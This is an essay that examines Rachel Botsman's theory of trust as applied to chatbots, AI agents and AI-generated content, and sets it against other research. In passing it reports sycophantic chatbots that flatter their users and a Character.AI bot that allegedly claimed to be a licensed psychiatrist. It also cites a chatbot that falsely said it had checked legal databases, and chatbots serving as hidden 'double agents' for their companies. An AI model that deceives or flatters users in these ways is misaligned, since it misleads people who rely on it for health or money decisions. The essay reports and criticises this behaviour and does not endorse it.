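# Rachel Botsman on trust in chatbots and AI agents

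## Botsman's newsletter and her theory of trust

Rachel Botsman writes and lectures on how people decide whom and what to trust, and how technology changes those decisions. Her first book, *What's Mine Is Yours* (2010), was about the sharing economy, in which strangers rent each other rooms, cars and tools through websites. *Who Can You Trust?* (2017) was about trust itself, and an audiobook, *How to Trust and Be Trusted*, followed. Saïd Business School's profile *Rachel Botsman* lists her as an Associate Fellow at Oxford, where she has taught an MBA elective called "Trust in the Digital Age" and contributed to an executive diploma in AI for business. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she has applied her ideas to chatbots, AI-made content and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as sending email or buying things.

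She also publishes a newsletter, *Rethink with Rachel*, on Substack. Some readers say in comments on an early introductory post that they had followed her on LinkedIn before she moved. The newsletter directory Reletter listed 266 issues by June 2026 and dated the founding to four years earlier. In *Welcome to Rethink with Rachel!*, Botsman reports over 82,000 readers in more than 130 countries and promises one idea every Monday. A later interviewer, at Thought Economics, put the number of subscribers above 90,000. The weekly letter is free, and paying subscribers also get discussions, reading lists and the full archive.

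AI takes up a small part of Botsman's newsletter, *Rethink with Rachel*. She published twelve posts between 9 June and 18 August 2025, and two of them name AI in the title or subtitle. One is a reader discussion on 4 August, "How is AI impacting your thinking?", with prompts for an "AI self-audit", and the other is an August roundup that lists "AI soup" among its topics. Other titles that summer concern waiting, office suggestion boxes and Leonardo da Vinci's to-learn lists. On 25 August she posted "Turning down the noise", subtitled "A note on the future of Rethink". Reletter lists five issues for roughly March to June 2026, well short of one a week. Their subjects include Darwin's letters, the vents of a greenhouse she is helping to restore in Oxford, and "the lost art of not knowing", and none of them names AI in its title or opening lines. This is a rough count, since AI may come up elsewhere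 in a post, but most of her detailed arguments about AI are in her articles and interviews.

### What Botsman means by trust

Botsman defines trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown". The phrase appears at the front of her 2017 book, and she has repeated it in interviews since. She told TIME in 2024 that many social scientists describe trust as knowing that another person will do what you expect. Her definition is meant to correct this view, which she finds odd because someone who already knows the outcome has no need of trust. In *Trust Shift w/ Rachel Botsman*, a Futures Podcast interview about the book, she described risk as the gap between a comfortable known state and an unknown one, and trust as the bridge across that gap.

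Botsman is therefore suspicious of transparency as a cure for distrust. If a company publishes exactly how its algorithm works, she told TIME, it reduces the need for trust but does not increase trust. On the podcast, she gave the example of a friend who calls her marriage trusting but reads her husband's emails. A reader who runs a design firm raised a good objection in the comments on Botsman's Substack introduction. Suppose a self-driving car shows its passenger that it has detected the construction workers ahead. The car could still hit them, but the passenger now has a better reason for confidence. Transparency can reduce the unknown, as Botsman holds, but it can also provide evidence about whether people should rely on the car, and her theory needs a source of such evidence.

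Botsman says people make a "trust leap" when they take the risk of doing something new, or of doing something familiar in a new way. In Nordic Business Forum's *In algorithms we trust*, she argued that technology keeps pushing people into these leaps, citing eBay, Airbnb and Uber. Such leaps are hard to predict. She recalled on the Futures Podcast that her editor warned her against opening *What's Mine Is Yours* with Airbnb because the editor thought strangers would never trust one another. Leaps can also be small. In *Have You Got Trust Issues?*, which summarizes a 2025 interview with Botsman, the psychologist Laurie Santos gives speaking up in a meeting as an example. Botsman pairs the leap with a "trust pause", which means deliberately slowing down to ask whether a person or a piece of information deserves trust.

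That question concerns trustworthiness, which she distinguishes from trust. Trust is a state of mind in the person who gives it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a person, company or system deserve trust. Legal Business notes in an account of her work that the two do not always go together. People sometimes trust those who don't deserve it and withhold trust from those who do.

In her undated interview with Thought Economics, Botsman sorted the qualities into two pairs. Competence and reliability make up the "capability side"; empathy and integrity make up the character side. Her definitions, as The Learning Leader Show records them, are practical:

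- **Competence** is having the skills, knowledge, time and resources to do what you say you will do.
- **Reliability** is being dependable and consistent.
- **Empathy** is caring about other people's interests and how your actions affect them.
- **Integrity** is being honest about your intentions and motives, with words and actions that match.

Failures of capability are easier to repair. When Samsung's phones melted, Botsman told Thought Economics, the company could fix the product. Lost trust in a company's integrity is the hardest to repair, because a better phone will not win back people who no longer believe the company's motives align with their interests. She expects integrity to matter more in technology. In a 2023 ISACA interview, *Trust is not being destroyed just changing form*, she said the focus was moving from whether technology can do things to whether it does the right things.

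Botsman insists that any question about trust must specify the task, since a surgeon may be bad at babysitting. She told TIME that "Do you trust AI?" is too vague to answer and should always be followed by "to do what?"

### The four trust shifts

Botsman also describes the history of trust as a series of "trust shifts", or large changes in where people place their trust. Her 2017 book describes three. She added a fourth in September 2024 in *The vital role trust will play in the AI-powered future of work* (Botsman, 2024), which retells the sequence as a history of jobs.

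Her account begins with local trust, among people who know each other. Her examples are the carpenters, shoemakers and blacksmiths of a small community, where everyone would soon hear about a lie or a theft and the culprit would lose future earnings. Trust flowed sideways, from person to person. Overseas trade then created dealings too large and too distant for personal reputation, and people invented insurance, contracts, brands and brokers to make up for this. In this institutional stage, trust flowed upwards to leaders, experts, referees and regulators.

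Distributed trust arrived with the internet and the smartphone, about twenty years ago by Botsman's account. Trust again flows sideways between strangers, now through platforms, ratings and networks. Examples include a freelancer finding work on a marketplace and a traveller sleeping in a stranger's spare room. But Botsman notes that the platforms also gathered a good deal of trust themselves. In the fourth shift, autosapient trust, trust flows through an AI agent. Her example is her teenage son, who relies on AI tools to make decisions and solve problems for him.

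A new form of trust need not eliminate the old ones. Botsman wrote in 2017 that a farming village may still settle some matters by local reputation while taking others to the new town court.

The fourth shift seems to differ from distributed trust mainly in who makes the choice. Botsman already counted bots under distributed trust in 2017, and expected the idea to explain why people would let well-trained ones order their sushi or tell them whether they had cancer. Software also stood between the parties well before the current agents. On the Futures Podcast she observed that trust on Airbnb had partly moved from the host to the technology, as the company improved its recommendations, payments and instant booking. On Airbnb, though, the guest still reads the reviews and picks from the rooms the software ranks. An agent could pick the room and pay for it, and its user would then be relying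 on a host they had never looked at.

Botsman described the same progression with cars in TED's *How to trust in times of uncertainty (w/ Rachel Botsman)* (2025). A driver trusts an ordinary car to start, trusts one with parking assistance to judge space better than the driver does, and trusts a fully autonomous one to make decisions in dangerous situations. At each step the driver places more trust in a "what" and less in a "who". On this reading, distributed and autosapient trust differ in degree, which is slightly at odds with her description of the fourth shift as probably the most significant.

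The word "autosapient" almost certainly comes from Jeremy Heimans and Henry Timms, two writers on power and technology. Their article *Leading in a World Where AI Wields Power of Its Own* (2024) proposed calling the new AI systems "autosapiens": "auto" because they act without continuous supervision, and "sapiens" because they make complex judgments in context. Stern Strategy Group dates the article to the January–February 2024 issue of *Harvard Business Review*, about eight months before Botsman's. Heimans and Timms also wrote that "we are at the dawn of another major shift in how power works", and Botsman wrote the same of "how trust works". Timms was a visiting fellow at the business school where she teaches. The version of Botsman's article that her speakers' agency republished does not name either of them.

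Botsman applied Heimans and Timms's idea about power to trust, but left part of it out. They list four traits of autosapient systems: they are agentic (they act), adaptive (they learn), amiable (they befriend) and arcane (even their designers struggle to explain them). Heimans and Timms also warn that a very small number of companies are likely to control the underlying models, and that those companies' incentives differ fundamentally from everyone else's. If they are right, trust that flows through an agent also flows upwards to the firm that built it, which Botsman's arrows don't show. The fourth shift then starts to look like a return to institutional trust in a friendlier form.

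### Is trust like energy?

All four shifts rest on Botsman's claim that people have not stopped trusting. "Trust is like energy", she told TIME; it changes form and "doesn't get destroyed". The idea came from a question in her 2017 book about why people who say they do not trust bankers will share a ride with a stranger.

Read literally, this is a conservation law, and it fails. Physicists can say that energy is conserved because they can measure heat and motion in the same unit and add them up. Nobody has such a unit for trust, and Botsman's own rule about asking "to do what?" suggests why. Confidence in a bank to guard savings can't be added to confidence in a driver to stay on the road. She also describes trust as a belief, and beliefs can end. A patient who stops believing one doctor need not start believing anybody else. Botsman has also contradicted the law herself. In the World Economic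 Forum's *Trust in 2030* (2017), she predicted that as trust moved into the hands of the many "there will be more of it around", but the total of a conserved quantity cannot increase.

A weaker, testable version is that when people withdraw trust from institutions, they tend to place it somewhere else for similar purposes. Her evidence for this is lopsided. For the losses, the 2017 book cites surveys, including the communications firm Edelman's yearly Trust Barometer, in which the share of people in Britain who said they trusted the media fell from 36 to 24 per cent in one year. For the gains, it has mostly business figures, such as Airbnb's valuation of $31 billion and Tinder's 1.4 billion swipes a day. Those figures show that people used the services, but they are weak evidence of trust, especially on Botsman's definition. She holds that reducing the unknown reduces the need for trust,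 and ratings and detailed profiles reduce the unknown.

The figures in her 2024 article are even weaker support. Botsman cites a Gallup finding that 23 per cent of employees trust their organization's leadership to "do the right thing", and a Slack survey of more than 10,000 people in which over one in four desk workers did not feel trusted by their employers. Each measured trust at only one point in time, so neither can show that trust has fallen, let alone that it has gone elsewhere.

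Surveys that cover trust in other people as well as in institutions are more useful, because the theory of distributed trust predicts that the two should diverge. In its summary of the 2025 World Happiness Report, The Happiness Lab's *Have You Got Trust Issues?* (2025) describes both as "in steep decline", which is what one would expect if trust were being lost. Botsman wrote about the report in her newsletter on 31 March 2025, under the subtitle "Why trust is unravelling at the most personal levels". On 28 July, she introduced a post on five new trust reports with the line "Trust isn't lost — it's finding new paths and directions". The two lines are hard to reconcile unless trust is unravelling in some relationships and moving in others, which would be a sensible position but would mean giving up her comparison of trust to energy.

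Edelman's more recent findings give Botsman's theory mixed support. In April 2025 Edelman's *The Trust Report* argued that science suffers from misdirected trust rather than a lack of it, with people turning to politicized and unreliable sources, which is close to Botsman's view. According to Corporate Affairs Unpacked's somewhat mocking *It's trust time... and a new age* (2026), the 2026 Barometer found seven in ten people reluctant to trust anyone very different from themselves. This seems to count against distributed trust, which depends on confidence in strangers. A defender could reply that trust has become local again, but such an easy reply raises doubts about whether the theory can be tested. Algan, Blanc and Senik (2025), in *Trusting others*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, link low life satisfaction to distrust of institutions and to votes for anti-system candidates. Such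 a vote might express trust in someone new or protest by a person who trusts nobody, and if either would confirm the theory, it predicts nothing.

Botsman's own remarks offer support for both sides. She told Thought Economics that people who do not go to work or belong to a real-world community will find trust elsewhere, because "you need to trust people". In the same answer, she said that children who take fewer physical risks are losing trust in themselves and in others, but she did not say where that trust goes.

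A fair test would follow the same people for several years and ask about one task at a time, such as getting medical advice. The results would support the shift theory if people who lost confidence in doctors came to rely more on friends, influencers or chatbots for that advice. They would count against it if confidence in all of these sources fell together, or if people who lost confidence in doctors mostly went without advice or checked everything themselves. Comparisons between countries could also count against the theory if people in the places where institutions lost the most trust relied no more on strangers, platforms or AI than people elsewhere.

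## Why people trust chatbots, and when they should

In an interview with Thought Economics, Botsman explained trust in chatbots through the "vulnerability loops" that build trust between people. One person takes a risk by telling another something they have never told anyone. The listener has to notice the risk and treat the disclosure with care, and the loop strengthens if the listener reciprocates, perhaps with a similar experience. Botsman said AI tools are "incredibly good at replicating that". When a user types in a worry, the chatbot replies at once with empathy and validation, which gives the user a reason to confide again. But the imitation is incomplete, because a chatbot has no secret of its own to share in return.

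Botsman worries that people are getting out of practice at trusting one another. She told Thought Economics that they do not exercise trust enough with each other, yet hand these exchanges to digital tools almost instantly. In her earlier TED interview, on 3 March 2025, the host, Chris Duffy, described how his father strikes up conversations on New York buses about the books other passengers are reading. Botsman sees the father as giving trust and the passenger who answers as receiving it. She thinks people need such small exchanges to learn how to be vulnerable and how to look after someone else's confidences. She also thinks they will have fewer of them as they retreat to their homes and screens.

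This claim concerns a skill. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), who examine whether handing mental work to AI makes people less capable, distinguish skills, which people learn to do a task, from basic cognitive abilities. Someone could plausibly lose a skill through lack of practice while keeping the underlying ability. But Botsman gives no evidence that people who confide in chatbots confide less in their friends, and some may rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it. The distinction between skills and abilities also helps with the "AI self-audit" she offered newsletter readers in August 2025. People can check a skill fairly easily by occasionally doing the task without help, but a basic ability such as memory is much harder to check at home.

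### From "whos" to "whats"

Botsman told TED that people once trusted mostly other people, but now often can't tell whether they are trusting a "who" or a "what", such as an algorithm or a piece of generated content. With a "what", they also have to ask who is behind it. Chatbots are hard to place because they are "whats" that talk like people, and users readily anthropomorphize them, attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to them.

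Years before ChatGPT, Botsman watched her three-year-old daughter, Grace, begin to rely on an Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs Alexa. She described this in a 2017 New York Times essay, which Gulf News reprinted as *Co-parenting with Alexa the robot*. Within an hour of trying the speaker, Grace had told Alexa to shut up, then asked her mother whether it was OK to be rude to Alexa. The next morning, Alexa was the first "person" she greeted. On the third day, Grace asked it what she should do and which dress to wear, and Botsman eventually put the speaker in the closet. She wrote that people used to trust machines to do something, such as clean clothes, but now trust them to decide what to do. In *Co-Parenting With Alexa*, a reader, Hibbard (2017), predicted that such children would grow up to ask Alexa whom to vote for.

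Botsman also cited an MIT Media Lab study in which almost 80 per cent of the children thought Alexa would always tell the truth. The study had only 27 participants, aged 3 to 10, and other research suggests that children are less gullible. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, the psychologist Judith Danovitch finds that children of about four often test what a voice assistant knows. She overheard her own four-year-old asking Siri what colour shirt he was wearing.

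### Confiding without much trust

A 2019 experiment comes close to testing the vulnerability loop. At a music festival near Amsterdam, Dutch scientists asked nearly 300 people to share a secret in an anonymous online chat. They assigned each person at random to a priest (really a scientist) or a fairly basic chatbot. Some participants confessed to infidelity or described sexual abuse. Mother Jones' *All Too Human* (2026) reports that the secrets were equally intimate in both groups, but that participants trusted the humans more and feared judgment less with the chatbots.

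This is a problem for Botsman's account. If people confide in a chatbot because they trust it, those who confided just as much should have trusted it just as much. Her own view that lower risk calls for less trust suggests a simpler explanation. An anonymous chat with a machine that can't gossip or look shocked feels safe, so people can confide in it without trusting it very much. Wits University's August 2026 article *Trust* lists anonymity, low cost and constant availability among the reasons people take personal problems to chatbots. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) add that text hides the facial expressions and gaze that make people self-conscious. They also note that chatbots often collect data about their users, so the sense of safety can be mistaken.

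The festival chatbot was crude by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warmer one would also win more trust. Gulati and Oliver think it would, based on earlier research rather than an experiment of their own. They name four drivers of trust in chatbots: fluent language, human-like cues such as expressions of empathy, prompt and consistent replies, and ease of use. Botsman's loop covers empathy and promptness but not fluency or ease of use, which could lead someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet to trust a chatbot.

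*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. It cites a meta-analysis of five kinds of AI, in which a system's performance predicted trust in all five but mattered relatively less for chatbots and social robots than for automated vehicles and general algorithms. That leaves room for warmth to matter. The review also cites a preprint in which people saw "sycophantic" AI tools, which flatter and agree with their users, as more intelligent and more moral. If that result holds up, validation both comforts people and makes the chatbot look competent, so users may believe it on subjects where agreement is no help.

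Human-like design can backfire too. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* presents a theoretical model of perceived agency, meaning how far a system seems able to think, plan and act for itself. A name and a voice make an AI seem more agentic, which can make it look capable and benevolent. But people hate being betrayed, and a failure feels more like betrayal when it comes from something that seemed to have a choice. Users are also more likely to hold the AI responsible, rather than its designer, when it seems to have more agency. If so, people are most likely to forget Botsman's question about who is behind the "what" when the AI seems most like a person. The model still needs testing, and Everett and colleagues caution that human-like design may have different effects on different systems.

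People's stated trust is also a poor predictor of what they do. In another preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants in several countries reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgments about as much on the advice of either. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 users in the US and UK, found that 35.5 per cent rarely or never check answers that sound confident. It also found that 83.9 per cent of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them every week. F-Secure sells security software and has an interest in such worries, but the pattern is plausible. It fits badly with Botsman's definition of trust as a confident relationship with the unknown, because many of these users seem to use chatbots without that confidence.

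### Which questions to take to a chatbot

In early 2024 Botsman told TIME that she trusted AI "for input and information" but not yet to make decisions about her health or money. By her TED interview a year later, she had become more open to using it for some of the emotional work in medicine. She said that if she writes a medical question while anxious, the AI can identify how she feels as well as what she is asking, and respond appropriately, though she had wanted to believe it was incapable of empathy. She had thought of AI's inability to feel as a limitation but now saw it as a strength, because people who work in healthcare, education and mental health burn out from absorbing other people's distress. She argued that AI could take on the work of recognizing and responding to emotions, leaving people free for support, physical contact and care.

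Duffy questioned this, imagining a doctor who walks in, recites that it sounds very hard, pats the patient on the back and leaves. Botsman shared some of his concern that the exchange could feel artificial. But she replied that patients say the AI feels more empathetic, and that it can consider previous cases a doctor has no time to read.

Research supports her on how chatbots' replies come across. The Prompt Index's *Are AI Chatbots More Empathetic Than Doctors?* describes a review of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with clinicians. In text exchanges, the chatbots mostly scored higher for empathy. For versions of ChatGPT, the pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average ChatGPT reply would outscore about four in five of the clinicians' replies. *In praise of empathic AI*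 makes a broader case close to Botsman's. It was written by researchers who had disagreed about the value of empathy but agree that expressions of it from AI could improve people's welfare, despite serious pitfalls.

None of this shows that patients are better off. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* notes that such studies did not measure harms, including those from missed warning signs or inappropriate advice. In Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that chatbots designed to show empathy lull users into thinking the chatbot understands them. Botsman made nearly the same complaint about influencers when she told Thought Economics that younger people tend to trust someone based on how that person makes them feel, without pausing to ask whom they are trusting. A patient who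 trusts a chatbot's diagnosis because it seems to listen is making the same mistake. Empathy ratings are good evidence about comfort, but a hospital would need other evidence to know whether the advice was right.

Botsman's distinction between information and decisions is also hard to apply. Someone who asks a chatbot whether chest pain can wait until morning is asking for information, but the answer may well decide whether they call an ambulance. A safer test would be how much harm a wrong answer could do and how easily the user could catch it. Chatbots can also give people false reasons to trust them. On 5 May 2026, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that Pennsylvania had sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI characters. Its chatbot had allegedly told a state investigator that it was a doctor of psychiatry licensed in the state.

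Botsman's rule of always asking "to do what?" is better supported. Everett and colleagues recommend almost the same question, "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. A chatbot that answers medical questions is both healthcare AI and generative AI, so people's trust in it may depend on how someone describes it to them.

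Asking "which AI" also matters for accuracy. The philosopher P.D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that users could not decide whether to believe a chatbot from a single error rate, because the rate varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the models. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recommend "hopeful skepticism" in place of trust, which leaves most of the checking to the user. Botsman hopes developers will take on some of it. She suggested to TIME that they might program AI to admit when it does not know an answer and to send the user to a person or another source.

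### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that Botsman is asking the wrong question, because people can rely on a machine but can't trust it. On this view, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill or sense of commitment. A chair has neither, so people can only rely on it to hold. Everett and colleagues quote one critic who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Magnus makes a related argument about chatbots. When people take a student's word that she comes from Vermont, they assume that she knows where she is from and is being sincere. A sincere speaker says what she believes, and Magnus holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. Some of his examples have dated since he revised the paper in 2024, such as the chatbot that claimed to have checked legal databases it couldn't consult. Many chatbots can now look up sources, which makes them more useful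 but doesn't make them sincere.

The objection doesn't apply to Botsman's definition, because "a confident relationship with the unknown" requires nothing of the thing a person trusts. But the definition may be too broad. A sailor can have a confident relationship with tomorrow's weather, and few people would call that trust. Everett and colleagues offer a better defence by pointing out that people do treat AI as something they can trust, whatever trust requires in theory. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is probably enough for Botsman's account, since she mostly studies what people do.

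Botsman's account of trustworthiness has a bigger problem. Two of her four traits are empathy and integrity. She divides empathy into parts, so that AI can recognize and respond to a feeling without having one. She has no similar solution for integrity, which requires honesty about one's intentions. She told TED that once people work out what they should and shouldn't trust AI to do, it can start to "carry more integrity" and to feel as if it is serving their best interests. But a chatbot could feel that way to its users and still work against them. If it has no intentions of its own, the intentions that matter are those of the company that trains and sells it.

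### A friend or a company's service

The security expert Bruce Schneier centers his argument on that company in his essay *AI and Trust* (4 December 2023). He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a friend's character, from social trust, the confidence that strangers and organizations will behave predictably because laws and security systems constrain them. Asking a friend to deliver a package across town takes interpersonal trust, while paying the post office to do it takes social trust. People confuse the two when they think of a company as a friend. Schneier expects them to do this more with AI because they will talk to it in ordinary language and want it to know everything about them so that it can help.

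Schneier calls such services "double agents", because they appear to work for the user while also working for their owners. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it is the best deal, or because the hotel paid the AI company. He stresses that the human-like interface is "a design choice", and that companies could make their chatbots look more like search engines. Gulati and Oliver similarly suggest thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose goals the deploying organization sets. They point to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. They also list empathy and active listening among the traits of an effective salesperson, which makes Botsman's vulnerability loop look less benign.

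Botsman noticed the commercial motive early. In 2017 she called Alexa "a corporate algorithm in a black box" and pointed out that the Echo Look, a camera that rated its owner's outfits, came from a company that also sold clothes. She told TED that people should ask who is behind the "what", which is Schneier's question. But her vulnerability loop includes only the user and the tool. It leaves out the company, which may profit from what the user confides, so the user is taking a risk with the company too. Including the company also weakens her claim that trust is moving from "whos" to "whats", because Schneier would probably say that the "who" is still there but harder to see.

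Schneier may overestimate how confused people are. The festival-goers in the Dutch experiment trusted the humans more, and most of F-Secure's active users had misgivings about chatbots they used every week. A person can know that a chatbot is a company's product and still find it comforting late at night. Explaining this to them would do little to protect them, which strengthens Schneier's case for regulating the companies. He wants those who hold people's data to have a fiduciary duty to act in those people's interests, as doctors and lawyers do for their clients, and he wants publicly built models as an alternative to corporate ones. Botsman told TIME that guardrails are necessary but do not always restore confidence. A fiduciary duty would be worth having even if it restored no confidence, because users could sue a company that exploited what they had confided.

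## AI-made content and trust in information

Botsman's question about who is behind the "what" is harder to answer for an article, song or video that AI may have made than for a chatbot. Someone who confides in a chatbot can find out which company runs it, but such content often comes without comparable information.

Botsman has said fairly little about AI-made text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes of real people. But her description of how people used to judge the news suggests why a missing author matters. In an undated interview with the business podcast Masters of Scale, she said that older generations asked first who was delivering the information, such as a newsreader or a scientist, and then which outlet it came from. A named journalist who gets a story badly wrong can lose readers or a job, which gives the journalist a reason to be careful and readers a reason to believe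 the story without checking it. If a program writes the story and an anonymous website posts it, nobody's reputation is at stake, though the story may look just as good.

Readers here lose someone who is accountable for the story, which is not quite the same as losing a human author. A newspaper that uses AI to write up football results is still accountable for those reports, while a person posting anonymously on a forum isn't accountable for anything they write. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI does not meet the conditions for a trustworthy source of information. If he is right, the newspaper can't pass its responsibility on to the model and has to make sure itself that the reports can be trusted.

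Some people may prefer information with no human author. In Amanpour and Company's *AI and the Trust Revolution* (2025), Yasmin Green, who runs Google's Jigsaw unit, and the anthropologist Gillian Tett gave a history of trust very close to Botsman's, ending in a new era of chatbots. Green described a study in which people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with a chatbot. After two or three exchanges, their belief was 20 per cent weaker on average, and the effect lasted for months. Green said this was because people suspect other people of having an agenda but felt the chatbot was neutral. Green works for a company that makes chatbots, and a chatbot that seems neutral may still be biased. But if Green is partly right, the lack of a human author doesn't always reduce trust, and a chatbot that spread falsehoods could also benefit from seeming neutral.

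### Experts and tired readers

Botsman connects the problem of AI-made content to a longer decline in deference to experts. On TED's podcast, Chris Duffy told her about trying to find out whether the air near his home was safe during the Los Angeles wildfires. The usual air quality index does not measure wildfire ash. He asked friends what they were doing and watched a webinar with six scientists, who did not all agree. Botsman replied that for decades people in Britain had looked up to the BBC, universities like hers and even weather presenters, and believed what they said. Most people no longer do this by default, she said, even if they respect the institutions. They gather fragments from friends, family and influencers, and each person must "become the filter for deciding what is true".

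Botsman thinks people filter information poorly because they have motives. A runner who wants to go out will find plenty of evidence that the air is clean. Botsman also describes filtering as exhausting, "a real burden that never stops". While training for a marathon, she wrote down the advice she found and counted about 15 contradictions. She told Masters of Scale that she had "properly injured" herself by following running influencers, although she studies this kind of mistake professionally.

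Duffy's story only partly supports her account of experts. He said he still deferred to scientists but was frustrated that they had no single answer. People who got their information from one evening broadcast may have seen less disagreement because the broadcast left it out. Some of today's fatigue probably comes from seeing how uncertain experts are, and more deference would hide that uncertainty without resolving it.

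### The trust pause

Botsman's first remedy is the trust pause, which puts back some of the friction that designers have spent years removing from apps. CIPD's *Book review* of *Who Can You Trust?* mentions it among her recommendations from 2017, before ChatGPT existed. She has since put more emphasis on speed. She told Thought Economics that an influencer can win trust in 15 seconds of video with the right music and mood, and she considers the speed at which people give trust away a deeper problem than misinformation.

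Her interviews with Masters of Scale and TED contain enough questions to turn the pause into a procedure:

1. Stop before believing, sharing or acting on the information.
2. Ask who is behind it, and what their intentions and motives are.
3. Ask whether they understand your situation.
4. Ask why you want or need it to be true.
5. Look for information that points the other way.

This example is invented and is not Botsman's. A woman with a sore knee sees a video in which a doctor says a supplement rebuilds cartilage. She stops before ordering it. The account that posted the video sells the supplement, and she can't find the doctor's name on the medical register. Whoever made the video doesn't know that she takes blood thinners. She also admits to herself that she wants the claim to be true because she is afraid of surgery. She asks her pharmacist, who says the evidence is poor and the supplement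 could interact with her medicine, so she doesn't buy it.

She doesn't check the doctor's lips for signs of a deepfake, and she is probably right not to. Deezer (2025), a music-streaming service, commissioned an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, and according to press reports, 97 per cent could not tell AI-made songs from human ones. The survey covered songs rather than videos, but if people can't hear the difference, listening again more slowly won't help much, while asking who uploaded the song might.

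The pause is particularly useful against scams. A forensics expert told Scientific American that generative AI is "supercharging" fraud through fake voice calls to grandparents and chief executives. A scammer who imitates a grandson and urgently asks for money relies on the grandmother not stopping to think. If she hangs up and calls her grandson's usual number, she can check the story however convincing the voice was.

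The pause is less useful against repetition, which AI makes easier, because a person who pauses over one post may already have scrolled past the same claim many times. Duffy told Botsman that false information could still influence him after he had learned that it was false. A February 2026 column in Jewish World Review attributes this to the "illusory truth effect", in which repeating a claim makes it feel true. Research from 2015 found that this happens even when people know the claim is false.

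### Verify, then trust

Botsman told TIME in 2024 that the old rule "trust, but verify" had given way to "verify, then trust". Under the new rule, the woman with the sore knee looks for the doctor on the register before she buys the supplement.

This advice is hard to reconcile with Botsman's definition, which ties trust to the unknown. A reader who has fully verified a claim knows it is true and doesn't need to trust it. In the same interview she complained that people who rely on transparency have "kind of given up on trust", and the same objection applies to her slogan if taken literally.

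It makes more sense as advice to verify the source and then trust the claim. The woman in the example never tested the supplement. She took her pharmacist's word because she had good reason to think the pharmacist was qualified and had nothing to gain. In Botsman's terms, she looked for evidence of trustworthiness and then trusted. Checking the source also saves a lot of time, because a reader who has checked a newspaper's reporting several times can reasonably believe the next story without checking it. The reader still has to ask "to do what?", since a paper that is reliable on elections may be unreliable on nutrition.

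Even checking sources takes more time than most people have, and Botsman recognizes that people can't verify everything. *The real danger of deepfakes*, a newsletter essay Roughol wrote several years ago, quotes her as saying "we have to trust someone or something, or we couldn't leave the house". Botsman also told TED that "we shouldn't ever be the filter of factual information", because of the motives that distort people's judgment. But her slogan makes people that filter by requiring them to verify everything before they trust it.

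Editors, librarians and fact-checkers could follow it more easily, because each of their checks serves many readers. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* (2026) treats verification and authentication as pillars of reliable information online, but warns that verification is getting harder as synthetic content becomes cheaper and more convincing. The column in Jewish World Review predicts that trust will "recentralize" as AI-made content overwhelms the open web, and that people will fall back on recognizable institutions, named authors and visible editing. That would partly reverse the move to distributed trust. Green's remarks on Amanpour and Company support the prediction about named authors more than the one about institutions. She said that young people who regularly read a news outlet tend to follow individual journalists there and don't much care about the brand.

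Suspicion can also do harm when people apply it to everything. Persuasion's *You Can't Trust Anything Anyone Writes* says that AI is creating "a crisis of authenticity", but a reader who took its title as a rule would reject a great deal of honest writing. Suppose that 10 of every 100 stories are false. A reader who believes all of them makes 10 mistakes. A reader who disbelieves every fifth story without checking rejects, on average, 2 false stories and 18 true ones, and still believes 8 false ones, which makes 26 mistakes. Rejecting stories reduces mistakes only if most of the rejected stories are false. Botsman's questions about motives might help readers pick out the false stories, which a vague feeling that everything is fake will not do.

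### Is the deepfake threat overstated?

Some researchers have long thought that people worry too much about deepfakes. Roughol quotes one of them, Emerson Brooking, who called the threat "incredibly overstated and a way for consultants to make money". One of his examples is a campaign around a US midterm election in which Russian actors claimed to have controlled the vote. Their website was crude and full of spelling errors, but they didn't need a convincing forgery. They hoped journalists would report the claim and so spread the idea that Americans couldn't trust their institutions. The journalists ignored it. On this view, a fake succeeds when it gets attention from people who are ready to believe it, and realism adds little. People also forged documents and staged photographs long before AI, and courts learned to ask where such evidence came from.

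Brooking made that remark when deepfakes were much less convincing, but a campaign from August 2026 fits his argument well. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, notes that the operators built a fake think tank with its own "sovereignty" index, filled its site with material and used social media to send people there, rather than relying on dramatic deepfakes. According to Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, they used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, and 34 of the 36 institute articles that OpenAI reviewed were copied from elsewhere online. The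 campaign's reach was limited, though some associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

A reader who checked only the content of those copied articles could confirm every fact and still lend credibility to a front organization. Asking who is behind an article, as Botsman recommends, would be more useful. The campaign also suggests that her account of experts goes too far. Its operators invented a community of experts, so they must have thought that expertise still impressed some people. They may have been wrong, given how few people they reached.

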